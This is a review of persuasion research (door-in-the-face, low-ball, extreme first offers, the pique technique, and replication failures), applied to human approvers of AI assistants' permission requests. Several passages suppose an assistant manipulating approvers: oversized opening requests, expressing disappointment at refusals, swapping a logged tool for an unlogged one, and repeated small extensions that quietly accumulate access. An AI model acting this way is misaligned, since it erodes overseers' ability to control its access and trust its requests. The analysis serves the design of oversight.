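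Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2011), in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, also list face-to-face contact among the conditions that meta-analyses have established. This condition is probably too strict to offer reassurance about software. Miller's team used the telephone, Guéguen (2003) raised charitable donations with the tactic over the internet, and *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* found that it worked better than a direct request across various media.

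A delay between the two requests is a firmer limit on the effect. Cann, Sherman and Elkes (1975) telephoned people and asked them to stand on a pavement for two hours counting cars. Most refused. The caller then asked them to pass on 15 road-safety brochures to friends. When the second request came in the same call, nearly 90 per cent agreed, compared with 62 per cent of people who heard only the brochure request. When it came in another call seven to ten days later, 50 per cent agreed, which is no better than the direct request and perhaps worse.

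One of Dolinski's own experiments shows that a delay before the second request has a different effect when people have agreed to the first than when they have refused it. He visited student dormitories with two requests on behalf of a blind student, one to fill in a 30-minute survey and the other to read five pages of a textbook into a recorder. About half of students would agree to either request when asked directly. Each student heard both requests, in either order, and the second came either immediately or two to three days later.

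| Answer to the first request | Agreed to the second, made at once | Agreed to the second, made 2–3 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 59 of 98 (60%) | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| No | 59 of 102 (58%) | 40 of 103 (39%) |

Comparing across each row is fair, because the delay did not depend on the student's answer. Comparing the two rows with each other would be misleading, since students who agreed the first time may be more helpful in general. Waiting raised compliance among those who had agreed and lowered it among those who had refused. Tybout, Sternthal and Calder (1983) had proposed an explanation. At the second request, people can attend to what they did last time or to what the other person is doing now. Someone who refused remembers refusing, which is a reason to refuse again, but also sees the requester backing down, which is a reason to agree. The concession is vivid for a minute or two,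 but after a few days the person remembers only the refusal.

The second request in this experiment was different in kind from the first but no smaller, yet 58 per cent of the people who refused the first granted the second at once. In the museum experiment, where the two requests were clearly alike, one refuser in sixteen did. Dolinski suggests that people who can't easily compare two requests treat the new one as a concession. An assistant that asks for a folder, is refused, and immediately asks for something else might benefit in the same way without asking for any less.

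The kind of cause matters too. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon concluded that the tactic works only for requests that help others, though Ebster and Neumayr (2008) used it successfully to sell home-made cheese. It can reduce agreement when people may think the cause is wrong. Magdalena Paska (2002) asked drivers in a supermarket car park to sign a petition for removing the parking spaces reserved for disabled people, and 37.5 per cent signed. When she first asked drivers to collect signatures for the petition, all refused, and only 12.5 per cent then signed it. In her second experiment, a third of students signed a petition against public support for the homeless when asked directly, but none did after refusing to join a protest. Perhaps the larger request made people think about what they were supporting. A request for access to a project's files is neither charitable nor obviously wrong, so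 an approver's decision falls between these extremes.

An opening request can also be too large. Several experiments that Jordan cites, beginning with Even-Chen and colleagues (1978), found that after an excessive or illegitimate first request, fewer people agreed to the smaller one than when it was made alone. Size alone can't explain this, since the request for two years of weekly counselling was enormous and still worked. Counselling is a familiar kind of volunteering, so students could believe the request was sincere. An assistant that asked for control of every server in order to edit one file would find it harder to seem sincere.

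Some people react badly even to an ordinary version of the tactic. UT News' *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes experiments by Henderson in which people who tend to think abstractly rated themselves as more selfish after rejecting an extreme request for a good cause. Without such a request, they rated themselves no more selfish than concrete thinkers did. Three further experiments, with 710 participants, compared the tactic with a plain request and found that it can backfire with abstract thinkers. Self-perception theory would predict this, because people who can conclude that they are helpful after agreeing to a small request can also conclude that they are unhelpful after refusing a request.

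### Why would a refusal help?

The theory of reciprocal concessions explains why the same person must make both requests, since people owe a concession only to the person who made one. It doesn't explain well why the effect weakens when the second request is delayed. Dolinski points out that people send Christmas cards to those who sent them one a year ago and lend money to friends who helped them a decade earlier, so a debt of this kind should not lapse within a week. Tusing and Dillard (2000) also found that people see the exchange as helping rather than bargaining. Early meta-analyses found no link between the size of the concession and the size of the effect, which the theory seems to require. Later analyses with a finer measure of concession size did find one, so that objection is now much weaker.

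Perceptual contrast is a simpler explanation, in which an afternoon seems short after a request for two years. Miller and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two explanations. In a concession, the requester normally gives something up and the listener is spared something, and the researchers varied these separately. One group of students refused two years of weekly volunteering and was then asked for two hours. For two other groups, both requests were for two hours, one of office work and one of counselling. The caller told one of these groups that the second job was less useful to him personally, and the other that it was easier for the student.

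| Second request | Agreed by telephone | Kept the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the first | 76.5% of 17 | 64.7% |
| Described as easier for the student | 78.9% of 19 | 57.9% |
| Described as less useful to the caller | 40.0% of 20 | 25.0% |
| The only request (control) | 28.6% of 21 | 14.3% |

Telling students that the request was easier for them worked as well as the full tactic, while telling them that the caller was giving something up made no reliable difference. Miller's team concluded that the tactic works through contrast rather than concession, but the wording may explain the result. "Easier for you to do" is itself a reason to agree, and the control group never heard it. "Not as advantageous to me" implies that helping will do the caller less good, which is a reason to decline.

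Other evidence counts against the contrast explanation. Students who heard about the two-year post and the zoo trip together could make the same comparison, and most refused. Miller's team replied that a person may have to consider the large request alone and reject it before it can serve as a standard. Abrahams and Bell (1994) varied the size of the first request. A confederate in a waiting room asked people for either 30 hours or 10 hours of help with a march for people with AIDS and, after they refused, asked them to sponsor the march. Across both groups, 66.4 per cent agreed to sponsor it, compared with 25.9 per cent of those who heard only the sponsorship request, but the 30-hour opening worked no better than the 10-hour one.

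Three more explanations start from the discomfort of refusing. O'Keefe and Figge (1997) proposed that people feel guilty about refusing and agree to the smaller request to relieve that guilt. Guilt fades, so a delay between the requests should weaken the tactic. Few people feel guilty about refusing to buy something, so the tactic should also work less well for sellers than for charities. Pendleton and Batson (1979) thought that people worry about how a refusal looks and agree to the next request to repair the impression. Tusing and Dillard suggested that refusing reminds people of their own belief that they should help those in need. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* favours this last account, known as social responsibility, because it best fits the conditions under which the tactic works.

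The experiment by Terrier and colleagues bears on all three. A volunteer for a French charity approached 168 women at the University of Provence. He asked a quarter of them only to help on a single Saturday. He asked the rest to help every weekend for a year and, when they refused, made the Saturday request. When making the large request, he told some of this second group that he understood that some people were unable to accept, and told others that he had a hard time understanding this.

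- Saturday request only: 28.6 per cent agreed
- large request first, with no comment: 52.4 per cent
- large request first, "I understand": 31.0 per cent
- large request first, "I have a hard time understanding": 73.8 per cent

One considerate sentence removed nearly the whole effect, and one reproachful sentence increased it by about as much. Social responsibility alone can't explain this, because the need was the same in every version. Guilt and worry about one's image both can, but each has trouble explaining other findings. Helping anyone should relieve guilt, yet the tactic fails when a different person makes the second request. Pendleton and Batson found, as the image theory implied, that refusing a moderate request gives people more to repair than refusing an absurd one, but Reeves and colleagues (1991) could not reproduce the result. Dolinski thinks that several of these processes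 probably work together and that the situation determines which matters most, and the evidence gives little reason to insist on a single cause.

The mix of causes matters when a person approves an AI assistant's requests. Contrast doesn't depend on feelings about the requester, so a week of access could look modest beside a month no matter who asked. Guilt and impression management require an approver who cares what the assistant thinks of a refusal. If those were the main causes, an assistant that accepted every refusal graciously would gain little from being refused, and one that expressed disappointment would gain more.

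### Extreme first offers in bargaining

Negotiators open high for a related reason, and there is more research on this tactic. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who opened with an ambitious offer got much better terms than those who opened with a moderate one (g = 1.14, a very large effect for this field). But they also reached fewer deals (g = −0.42), and the people who received their offers were less satisfied (g = −0.40). By the usual conversion, −0.42 means that the odds of a deal fall by about half, so if 90 in 100 moderate offers led to agreement, about 81 in 100 ambitious ones would.

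The way researchers measure outcomes somewhat overstates how much an ambitious offer improves the terms of a deal. A negotiation that collapses has no final price, so the averages for price leave out the cases in which the ambitious offer failed. The estimate for failed deals, however, is based on only 13 effects.

In two further experiments with 2,121 people, Petrowsky and colleagues tested several mechanisms. High first offers drew higher counteroffers through selective accessibility, in which a figure brings to mind facts that would justify it. A buyer who hears a high price for a house, for example, starts thinking of its garden and oak floors. Anger explained why people broke off negotiations and felt dissatisfied. So in bargaining the first number pulls the other side's figure towards it, whereas in the contrast explanation of door-in-the-face, a large first request makes the later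 one seem smaller by comparison.

The research that best applies to an approver depends on how they can reply. If the assistant asks for 40 hours of computing time and the approver can answer "ten", they are bargaining, and the danger is that the approver would have said "five" if the assistant hadn't started at 40. If the approver can only allow or refuse, the zoo experiments are a closer match. Permissions often involve several terms at once, such as which files, for how long and with what logging, and Petrowsky and colleagues found that both the benefits and the drawbacks of an ambitious opening shrink as the number of issues grows. The drawbacks may also matter less for an assistant than for a seller, who can lose a sale for good if the price angers the buyer. An assistant may be free to return with a smaller request a minute later.

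## Do people keep to an agreement when its terms get worse?

Often they do, provided the terms don't get much worse. In published experiments, people who had agreed to a request on good terms accepted worse ones more often than people who heard the worse terms from the start. The average effect is larger than for the foot-in-the-door or door-in-the-face techniques. None of these experiments involved an AI. People made the requests in person or by telephone in all but one, where a website sent them by email.

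### Seven in the morning

Robert Cialdini and colleagues named the low-ball technique in 1978, after observing American car salesmen. As Dolinski recounts in *Sequential techniques of social influence*, they invited students to take part in a psychology study. They told the control group immediately that it started at seven in the morning. They told the low-ball group the time only after the students had agreed to take part, and then asked whether they were still willing. In the low-ball group, 56 per cent accepted the early start, compared with 31 per cent of the control group, and nearly everyone who accepted it came.

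In another experiment, the researchers asked students in dormitories to put up charity posters in their rooms. The control group knew before answering that they would have to fetch the posters from the ground floor within the hour. The other students agreed first. The experimenter then looked in his bag, found no posters left, and told them where to get some.

The remaining experiment took away a benefit and left the task unchanged. Students chose between two studies, A and B. B was slightly more attractive, but the researchers offered two course credits for A and only one for B, and 81 per cent chose A. The researchers then said they had made a mistake and that both studies earned one credit. Most of the students who had picked A stayed with it, though their reason for picking it was gone. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) gives the counts for all three experiments.

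| What got worse | Complied after a low-ball | Complied with a direct request |
|---|---|---|
| The study started at 7 a.m. | 18 of 34 (53%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| Students had to fetch the posters | 6 of 10 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Study A lost its extra credit | 29 of 48 (60%) | 15 of 48 (31%) |

The gap in the early-morning experiment would arise by chance about two times in a hundred, and the gap in the credit experiment less often. The poster experiment had only twenty participants, and its gap would arise by chance about one time in six.

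The credit experiment also tested whether the effect depends on people making the first agreement freely. In one version, the researchers pressed students hard to choose A. When the extra credit disappeared, 41 per cent of these students kept to their choice, compared with 60 per cent of those who had chosen for themselves. If the pressured group was about as large as the others, a difference this large would occur by chance roughly one time in fifteen, so the evidence that free choice matters is suggestive but not strong.

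Joule, Gouilloux and Weber (1989) tried a variant they called the lure, in which the thing people agreed to becomes unavailable and the requester proposes something else. They promised students 30 francs for an interesting experiment on emotions. When the students arrived, the researchers said it had been cancelled and offered them an unpaid memory experiment. Three times as many took part as in a control group that heard only about the memory experiment. However, the lured students had already made the journey, so staying took less effort than it would have for someone deciding at home.

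### Nineteen studies

Burger and Caputo searched a psychology database for English-language journal articles on the low-ball and found 19 studies. Adding up all the participants, they found that 53.7 per cent complied after a low-ball and 32.6 per cent after a direct request. The odds ratio is 2.41, and the correlation of 0.21 is a little higher than Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found for foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face. If 30 in 100 approvers would grant a direct request, an odds ratio of 2.41 means that about 51 would grant it after a low-ball. (The rows of the published table actually add up to slightly more participants than its printed totals. The corrected odds ratio is 2.38, so the slip makes no practical difference.)

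Adding up raw counts treats 19 very different studies as a single large experiment. In Joule's (1987) study of getting smokers to go without tobacco, 48 of 64 complied after a low-ball and 1 of 24 after a direct request. In one of Motes and Woodside's (1979) comparisons of buyers, 1 of 20 complied after a low-ball and 4 of 20 after a direct request. When results vary this much, their average is a poor guide to what will happen in a new setting. Pooling the counts can also distort the average itself, because a study of reluctant people may add many participants to one side of the comparison and few to the other. Here, pooling understates the tactic's effect. Comparing each low-ball group only with its own control group, and then combining the comparisons, gives an odds ratio of about 2.8.

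The missing studies are a greater worry, and they probably bias the result in the opposite direction. Burger and Caputo included only published work, and experiments that succeed are more likely to be published. Their search also missed some published work. *The influence of 'low‐balling' on buyers' compliance* (Motes, Brown and colleagues, 1986) returned to the question on which Motes and Woodside had found no advantage for the tactic, but it is not among the 19. Three of the included studies come from Nicolas Guéguen, and other researchers have since questioned some of his data.

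### How much worse can the terms get?

Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked people to donate to the American Cancer Society. The full donation was two dollars in every group, but only the control group heard that figure at the start. The researchers asked the others for a smaller sum and, if they agreed, asked them to add the rest for a special cancer programme.

| First request | Increase to reach $2 | Gave $2 |
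|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | One third | 15 of 37 (40.5%) |
| $1.00 | Double | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| $0.50 | Four times | 4 of 37 (10.8%) |
| $2.00 (control) | None | 10 of 38 (26.3%) |

The low-ball beat the direct request only when the price rose by a third. With groups this small, chance alone would produce such an advantage about one time in five. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the decline from 40.5 to 10.8 per cent. However, the experiment was not a pure low-ball. The extra money went to a separate programme, so donors may have heard a second request instead of the worse version of the first that the researchers intended.

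Burger and Caputo looked for the same pattern in other studies, but could use only the six of the 19 that had measured the size of the request in dollars or in a number of questions. Where the final request was at least 50 per cent larger than the initial one, 27.6 per cent complied after a low-ball and 35.5 per cent after a direct request, an odds ratio of about 0.7. All four studies in which the low-ball failed to raise compliance fell into this group. But a low-ball can still work when the increase is large. Katzev and Brownstein (1988) got people to agree to answer some mathematics questions and then roughly tripled the number. The low-ball raised compliance from 37 to 53 per cent in one version and lowered it from 73 to 60 per cent in the other.

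These figures are stronger evidence that the advantage disappears after a large increase than that it reverses. Chance would produce the eight-point deficit about one time in six, and the deficit shrinks to about five points when each group is compared only with its own control. There is even less evidence on small increases. Two comparisons together gave 60.3 per cent against 47.6, a difference that could also easily be due to chance. The line at 50 per cent comes from the donation study, and nobody has tested it as a threshold.

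Burger and Caputo suggest two reasons why a large increase might fail. One is reactance, the urge to do the opposite of what someone wants when they seem to be applying pressure. A person who agrees to buy a five-dollar raffle ticket and then hears that it costs fifteen may suspect a trick. The other is anchoring, in which people judge the later price against the initial one, so two dollars seems close to $1.50 but far from 50 cents. No experiment has tested either explanation directly.

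A later field experiment, not included in the meta-analysis, increased the size of the request much more. Masli and Terveen (2012), in *Evaluating Compliance-Without-Pressure Techniques for Increasing Participation in Online Communities*, emailed registered users of Cyclopath, a Minnesota cycling map that its users edit. They asked 953 people to agree to write one label for the map, which would take a minute, and 121 agreed. Six days later they told all 953 that Cyclopath had miscalculated and now needed 15 to 20 minutes from each person. A control group of 951 received only the longer request.

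About 7 per cent of the low-ball group and 6 per cent of the control group responded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The low-ball group applied 1,702 labels to the map and the control group 542, but this difference is also uncertain. A few prolific users did much of the labelling, and after adjusting for that, the researchers put the probability of such a result by chance at 6 per cent. The design also diluted any effect, since seven in eight of the low-ball group had never agreed to anything. The foot-in-the-door version, in which users first wrote one label, produced hardly more work than asking directly.

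### What holds people to the agreement?

Cialdini's team concluded that people become committed to the act. Someone who has freely decided to join a study keeps defending that decision after the conditions change. This explains why the tactic works whether the new terms add a burden or remove a benefit, and why pressure at the start weakens it.

Burger and Petty (1981) suspected that people commit themselves to the person who asked. They offered students course credit for taking part in an experiment, then revealed that there would be no credit. When the same experimenter asked again, 11 of 20 students agreed. When a different experimenter asked, 3 of 20 did, about the same as the 4 of 20 who agreed when asked directly to take part without credit. The study was the same in every case, and nearly equal numbers had agreed to it at first, so commitment to the act should have helped the new experimenter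 as much as the old one.

In another of their experiments, a visitor to student dormitories asked residents to display a poster for a multiple sclerosis charity. He gave some of them the poster and told others that he had just handed out the last one and would bring another. Ten to 15 minutes later, either he or a different representative came and asked for volunteers to work that evening. Only students still waiting for their poster volunteered more often than a control group, and only if the same visitor returned. The students who had put up a poster had kept their promise and apparently felt they owed nothing more. In foot-in-the-door experiments, by contrast, carrying out the small request strengthens the effect.

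People might also keep to an agreement because they want to look consistent, since someone who backs out after saying yes can seem insincere or mean. Burger and Cornelius (2003) tested this by interrupting people before they could answer the first request. The ordinary low-ball raised compliance from 16 to 40 per cent in one experiment and from 42 to 78 per cent in another. People who were interrupted complied significantly less often than those who had the chance to say yes aloud. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *14.3 Effects of Others’ Requests*, they complied even less often than people who heard only the final offer, because the withdrawn offer made the final one look bad.

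This is good evidence that saying yes aloud matters, but it doesn't show that the wish to look consistent is the reason. Burger and Caputo point out that a public promise also strengthens commitment to the act and to the person. Macmillan offers another explanation, cognitive dissonance, in which buyers silence their doubts by exaggerating the value of what they have agreed to buy. Burger and Caputo report that Cialdini's team tested and rejected that idea. They think the other three processes probably all contribute.

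Burger and Petty's results make the relationship with the requester the best supported of the three, and an experiment by Konrad Maj (2002), which Dolinski describes, also supports it. A bookshop employee offered students study materials for $15 at the start of a class, took the names of those interested, and returned at the end to say the price was actually $20. When he apologised and explained the mistake, 62.5 per cent bought them. When he only stated the new price, just under 25 per cent did, compared with nearly 34 per cent of students who had heard $20 from the start. Maj found similar results in a replication. A conversational AI can apologise courteously every time it revises its plans, but these experiments tested only requests made by people.

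The requester may not have to be a single person. Masli and Terveen later asked Cyclopath users to imagine receiving the emails. On a seven-point agreement scale, users in the low-ball group averaged 5.6 for the statement that they would accept because Cyclopath was asking, and 2.7 for the statement that they would accept whoever asked. They leaned towards calling the increase in work unfair (4.5). Most respondents had not taken part in the experiment, and people predict their own behaviour poorly, but the answers suggest that a loyal user can feel some commitment to a website or the community behind it.

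### Improving the offer before anyone answers

The "that's-not-all" technique also changes the terms, but in the listener's favour and before they have agreed to anything. Burger (1986) tested it by selling cupcakes. According to the website Changing Minds, 73 per cent of customers bought when the seller opened at a dollar and immediately dropped to 75 cents, compared with 44 per cent when the price was 75 cents from the start. In another of his experiments, the seller improved the deal without lowering the price, and the corresponding figures were 73 and 40 per cent.

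Later work supports the effect but suggests it is smaller. Lee and colleagues pooled 18 comparisons and found a correlation of 0.16, or about sixteen more buyers in a hundred by a rule of thumb. In his abstract (reproduced in the Bakadesuyo blog post *BUT WAIT… THERE'S MORE!*), Burger attributes part of the effect to anchoring, since the opening price changes what seems reasonable. One of his experiments suggested that the tactic works better than door-in-the-face. According to Changing Minds, the tactic depends on a fairly automatic response and works best on customers with no time to think. If so, an approver who reads each request before answering should be less susceptible than a customer at a cake stall.

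### When an approved plan grows

Suppose a coding assistant asks to change the files in one folder for an hour, with every change reviewed, and an approver agrees. Forty minutes later, it reports that the fault extends to two more folders and that it needs the whole afternoon. As in the seven o'clock study, the approver learns of the worse terms only after saying yes. If the human results carry over, the approver will agree more readily than if the assistant had asked for three folders and an afternoon at the start. The assistant could also use a version of the lure by getting approval for a tool that logs its actions, reporting that the tool is unavailable, and proposing one that keeps no log.

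When an AI comes back with worse terms, the approver is dealing with the same requester, as in the experiments where the tactic worked, unless another copy of the model has taken over. An approver who feels no obligation to software may still feel one to the colleague who gave it the task. The first approval is also on record, though it was a click rather than a promise made in person. Colleagues who can see it might wonder why the approver stopped a job that he or she had allowed an hour earlier.

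A jump from one hour to a week would multiply the time by 168, and the evidence on large increases gives little reason to think the earlier yes would help the assistant get approval. But the assistant could ask for 30 per cent more each time, and twenty such extensions would turn an hour into more than a week. In the classic experiments the terms get worse only once, so the results can't show whether people would compare the twentieth extension with the nineteenth or with the original hour. If approvers compare each request with the last one, every step will look modest, and low-balling will help the concessions accumulate. If they remember the original hour, the requests should soon start to look like a trick. An assistant that widens its work without asking isn't low-balling, because the approver never gets to decide again.

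Unlike Cialdini's students, approvers may be asked for more when the assistant has already changed half the files and stopping would leave a program that doesn't run. That is a sound reason to let it continue, and it would raise the approval rate even if the earlier yes had no psychological effect. A fair experiment would therefore show the direct-request control group, who had agreed to nothing, the same half-changed program and ask them to approve the rest of the afternoon's work. Voiding the first approval when its terms change would cancel the earlier yes, but the half-changed files would still give approvers a reason to continue.

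## How far can this body of experiments be trusted?

The experiments are good evidence that earlier requests can raise compliance with later ones, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is. Most of them were small, and failed experiments are less likely to be published. Two well-known findings from the same tradition also failed to replicate. All the evidence in this section comes from people responding to requests from other people, not from an AI.

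### Three tactics on one scale

Meta-analysts report their results in different units, so it helps to ask what each tactic would do in a group where 30 in 100 people grant a direct request. The odds of compliance in that group are 30/70, or 0.429. Multiplying them by the odds ratio gives the odds after the tactic, and dividing the result by one plus itself turns it back into a percentage:

- door-in-the-face: 0.429 × 1.46 = 0.626, and 0.626/1.626 ≈ 38 per cent
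- low-ball: 0.429 × 2.41 ≈ 1.033, and 1.033/2.033 ≈ 51 per cent

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports the foot-in-the-door effect as a correlation of 0.17, so another step is needed to convert it to an odds ratio. For two groups of equal size, r is the difference between their compliance rates divided by 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the compliance rate across both groups. If compliance rises from 30 to 46.5 per cent, p is 0.3825 and r is 0.165/0.972, or 0.17. The odds ratio is about 2.0. The same method converts the two correlations in the *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy*.

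| Tactic | Year of meta-analysis | Odds ratio | Compliance, up from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-in-the-face | 2001 | 1.46 | 38% |
| Door-in-the-face, verbal | 2025 | 1.8 | 43% |
| Door-in-the-face, behavioural | 2025 | 1.4 | 38% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 1984 | 2.0 | 47% |
| Low-ball | 2015 | 2.41 | 51% |

The foot-in-the-door figure measures the tactic under the best conditions, though the 2024 meta-analysis by Ferguson and colleagues gives a similar figure, about 49 per cent. The order of the rows doesn't rank the tactics, because each average comes from different people who heard different requests. The averages therefore can't show whether an assistant would gain more by low-balling an approver than by asking for too much first.

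The practical effect also depends on how often people would agree without the tactic. If approvers grant some dangerous permission only 5 times in 100, an odds ratio of 1.46 raises that to 7 and one of 2.41 raises it to 11. Both increases are small in percentage points, but the second more than doubles the number of dangerous permissions granted. These figures assume that the odds ratio stays the same at every baseline, which is doubtful, since door-in-the-face seems to work better where few people would agree anyway. The 2025 review also found that the effects of favourable conditions add up for verbal compliance, so the effect can be larger than the review's average.

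### Small experiments and missing ones

Publication bias arises when experiments that find an effect are published more often than those that don't. It distorts the evidence most when experiments are small. Suppose door-in-the-face raises compliance from 30 to 38 per cent, and many researchers test it with 30 people in each group. At that size, only a gap of about 24 points or more is statistically significant, and about one experiment in ten would find one by chance. If journals published only those experiments, readers would see an effect at least three times its true size.

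Researchers who want a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 30 to 38 per cent need about 550 people in each group. For a rise from 30 to 51 per cent, they need about 80. Only two of the 19 low-ball studies that Burger and Caputo collected had that many in both groups.

Pooling published studies does not remove publication bias, because the average reflects only the studies that were published. Statisticians therefore check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies that failed had gone unpublished. The 1984 foot-in-the-door analysis predates the tests now in common use. Burger and Caputo report no test for this bias. Ferguson and colleagues tested for it and found no sign that failed foot-in-the-door studies were missing, though all the foot-in-the-door results they pooled were published.

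Burger and Caputo's counts allow a rough check for publication bias in the low-ball studies. When each low-ball group is compared only with its own control group, the four studies with more than 100 participants give a combined odds ratio of about 2.2, and the 15 smaller ones give about 3.4. Publication bias would produce this pattern, but Joule's experiment with smokers accounts for much of the difference, and without it the smaller studies give 2.9. The remaining gap could easily be chance. An odds ratio of 2.2 would still raise compliance from 30 to about 49 per cent, so such bias would shrink the low-ball effect without removing it.

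An average can also lean too heavily on one contributor. Nicolas Guéguen's three low-ball studies supplied 500 of the participants. Without them, and using the printed totals, 367 of 664 people complied after a low-ball and 204 of 585 after a direct request:

(367/297) / (204/381) ≈ 2.31

Removing his three studies lowers the odds ratio only from 2.41 to 2.31. Comparing each group with its own control gives about 2.8 with or without them. The average therefore barely depends on these studies, though the recalculation doesn't test whether they are sound. The same check is impossible for the French street survey in which a run of yes answers raised compliance, because that finding comes from a single experiment.

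New experiments with sample sizes fixed in advance are a better safeguard than any statistical correction. Door-in-the-face has the strongest support of this kind, since the Cologne replication reproduced the effect. The Polish and Ukrainian repetitions of the household inventory experiment were much less encouraging for foot-in-the-door.

### The dissonance replication

Psychologists often explain the foot-in-the-door and low-ball tactics by people's wish to be consistent. The best-known theory of that wish is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. People feel uncomfortable when they notice that they have acted against their beliefs, and they may relieve the discomfort by changing those beliefs.

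In the standard experiment, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may refuse and tells the others to write. Students who feel free to refuse have no excuse for what they wrote, so the theory predicts that their opinions will move further towards the position they defended. Croyle and Cooper found this in 1983 with ten students in each group. The difference was 2.4 standard deviations (d = 2.40), which is enormous for psychology.

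*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with some improvements. Reviewers approved the design and analysis before data collection. Laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, wrote about other policies the university might look into.

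| Essay | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| For the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| On other policies, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students noticed whether they had a choice, but having one made no difference to their attitudes (d = −0.03). Writing in favour of the policy had a small effect (d = 0.26), but even these students remained firmly against it. Earlier experimenters usually dropped students who ignored the instructions, and these were probably the students least willing to change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues kept such students in their main analysis, and found the same pattern when they dropped them in a second one.

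It is unclear why writing the essay changed attitudes. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, as the theory predicts. But those who felt worst supported the policy least, which is hard to reconcile with discomfort driving the change. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) sets out and answers several objections to the replication. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the low-choice group, who were told to write, still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, which may have been enough to cause dissonance in both groups. Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer, yet researchers had taken the results as support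 for the theory.

Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. This is the most interesting objection, but the reanalysis compares students who differ in other ways too. Someone who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free while writing and also be less likely to change their attitude.

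Other objections concerned details, such as a short task before the essay or the stress of the pandemic. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if a short unrelated task can remove the effect, the effect would rarely appear in daily life, where people have nearly always just been doing something else. If pandemic stress were the explanation, it should also have hidden the effect of writing the essay, and it didn't.

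Their reply casts more doubt on the older literature than on any single objection. They collected 104 studies of this type. Excluding their own, the median number of students per group was 13.5 and the largest was 70, but detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology would take 86 per group. None of the earlier studies had a publicly registered plan.

The argument continued in 2025, when Harmon-Jones and colleagues published recommendations under the title "Valid replications require valid methods". The blog Replication Index replied with a post sceptically titled *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don't?*

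In the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, including Vaidis, conclude that the result casts doubt on the standard procedure but does not invalidate the theory. They note that research on the "meat paradox", the conflict felt by people who care about animals but eat them, recently held up in a registered replication.

The failure matters less for the request tactics than it may seem. The students rated a policy, and nobody asked them for a second favour, so the experiment did not measure compliance. Cialdini's team had also rejected dissonance as the explanation for the low-ball tactic decades earlier. The compliance effects could be real even if dissonance does not explain them, since people may keep to agreements out of loyalty to the requester or concern for appearances.

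The replication weakens the idea that people are bound only by what they freely chose, which already had only modest support from the low-ball experiment, where students under pressure kept to their choice less often. An overseer therefore can't count on "I only approved it because it's my job" as protection. The small effect of writing is also relevant to approvers who must write a justification for every permission they grant but not for refusals. They only write arguments for saying yes, though no experiment has tested whether that changes their later decisions.

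### Asking for $3.17

The pique technique replaces an ordinary request with an odd one, such as asking for 37 cents instead of a quarter. The oddness is supposed to interrupt an automatic refusal and make the listener think about the request. The technique involves no concession or earlier request, but the research resembles work on the three tactics, with students asking strangers for small favours in public places.

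In 1994, Santos, Leve and Pratkanis introduced the pique technique, which is to ask for an unusual amount of money. It raised the share of passers-by who gave money from 23 to 37 per cent. In two experiments by Burger and colleagues in 2007, it raised the share from 19 to 42 per cent and from 17 to 42 per cent.

In *Replicating the Pique Technique of Compliance-Gaining*, Feeley, Dietrich and Musone (2014) ran three experiments asking strangers to give $3 or $3.17 to charity. In the first, 21.4 per cent gave when asked for $3 and 15.4 per cent when asked for $3.17. In the second, the figures were 25 and 21.4 per cent. The third, with people leaving arts events, also found no significant advantage for the $3.17 request. The reported percentages and group sizes imply that, across all three, 20 of 99 people gave when asked for $3 and 20 of 96 when asked for $3.17.

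Feeley and colleagues acknowledge that their samples, like those of the earlier studies, were too small. But their experiments combined have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the gains of more than 20 points that Burger's team found.

The strangers who answered with a question or comment were far more likely to give (54 per cent against 7 per cent of the others in the first experiment). But the odd amount did not prompt more strangers to answer, so it apparently failed at the step that was meant to increase giving.

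The pique technique may have failed because three dollars was too much to ask. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* (2017) found that the technique beat ordinary requests when the amount was small, when the requester gave a reason, and in France. The result for France is harder to explain than the other two and may reflect who ran the experiments or how. The failures show that a gain of more than 20 points in two published experiments can disappear when another team asks for a different sum, though they aren't direct evidence against the three concession tactics.

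### People and decisions outside the experiments

None of the foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face or low-ball experiments described so far tested experts judging requests in their own field, or people paid to review requests. The participants were mostly students, shoppers, householders and passers-by. The 2025 review found that door-in-the-face works better on students than on other people, so an average that includes many students may overstate its effect on a security engineer.

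Expertise could protect an overseer by providing a standard that does not depend on earlier requests. A student has no settled view on how many hours to give to young offenders, so an earlier request can influence what seems reasonable. An engineer who knows that a repair needs access to two folders can judge a request against that need, whatever the assistant asked for last time. But approvers also handle requests outside their own specialism, and some of them may have little more basis for judging those requests than the student had.

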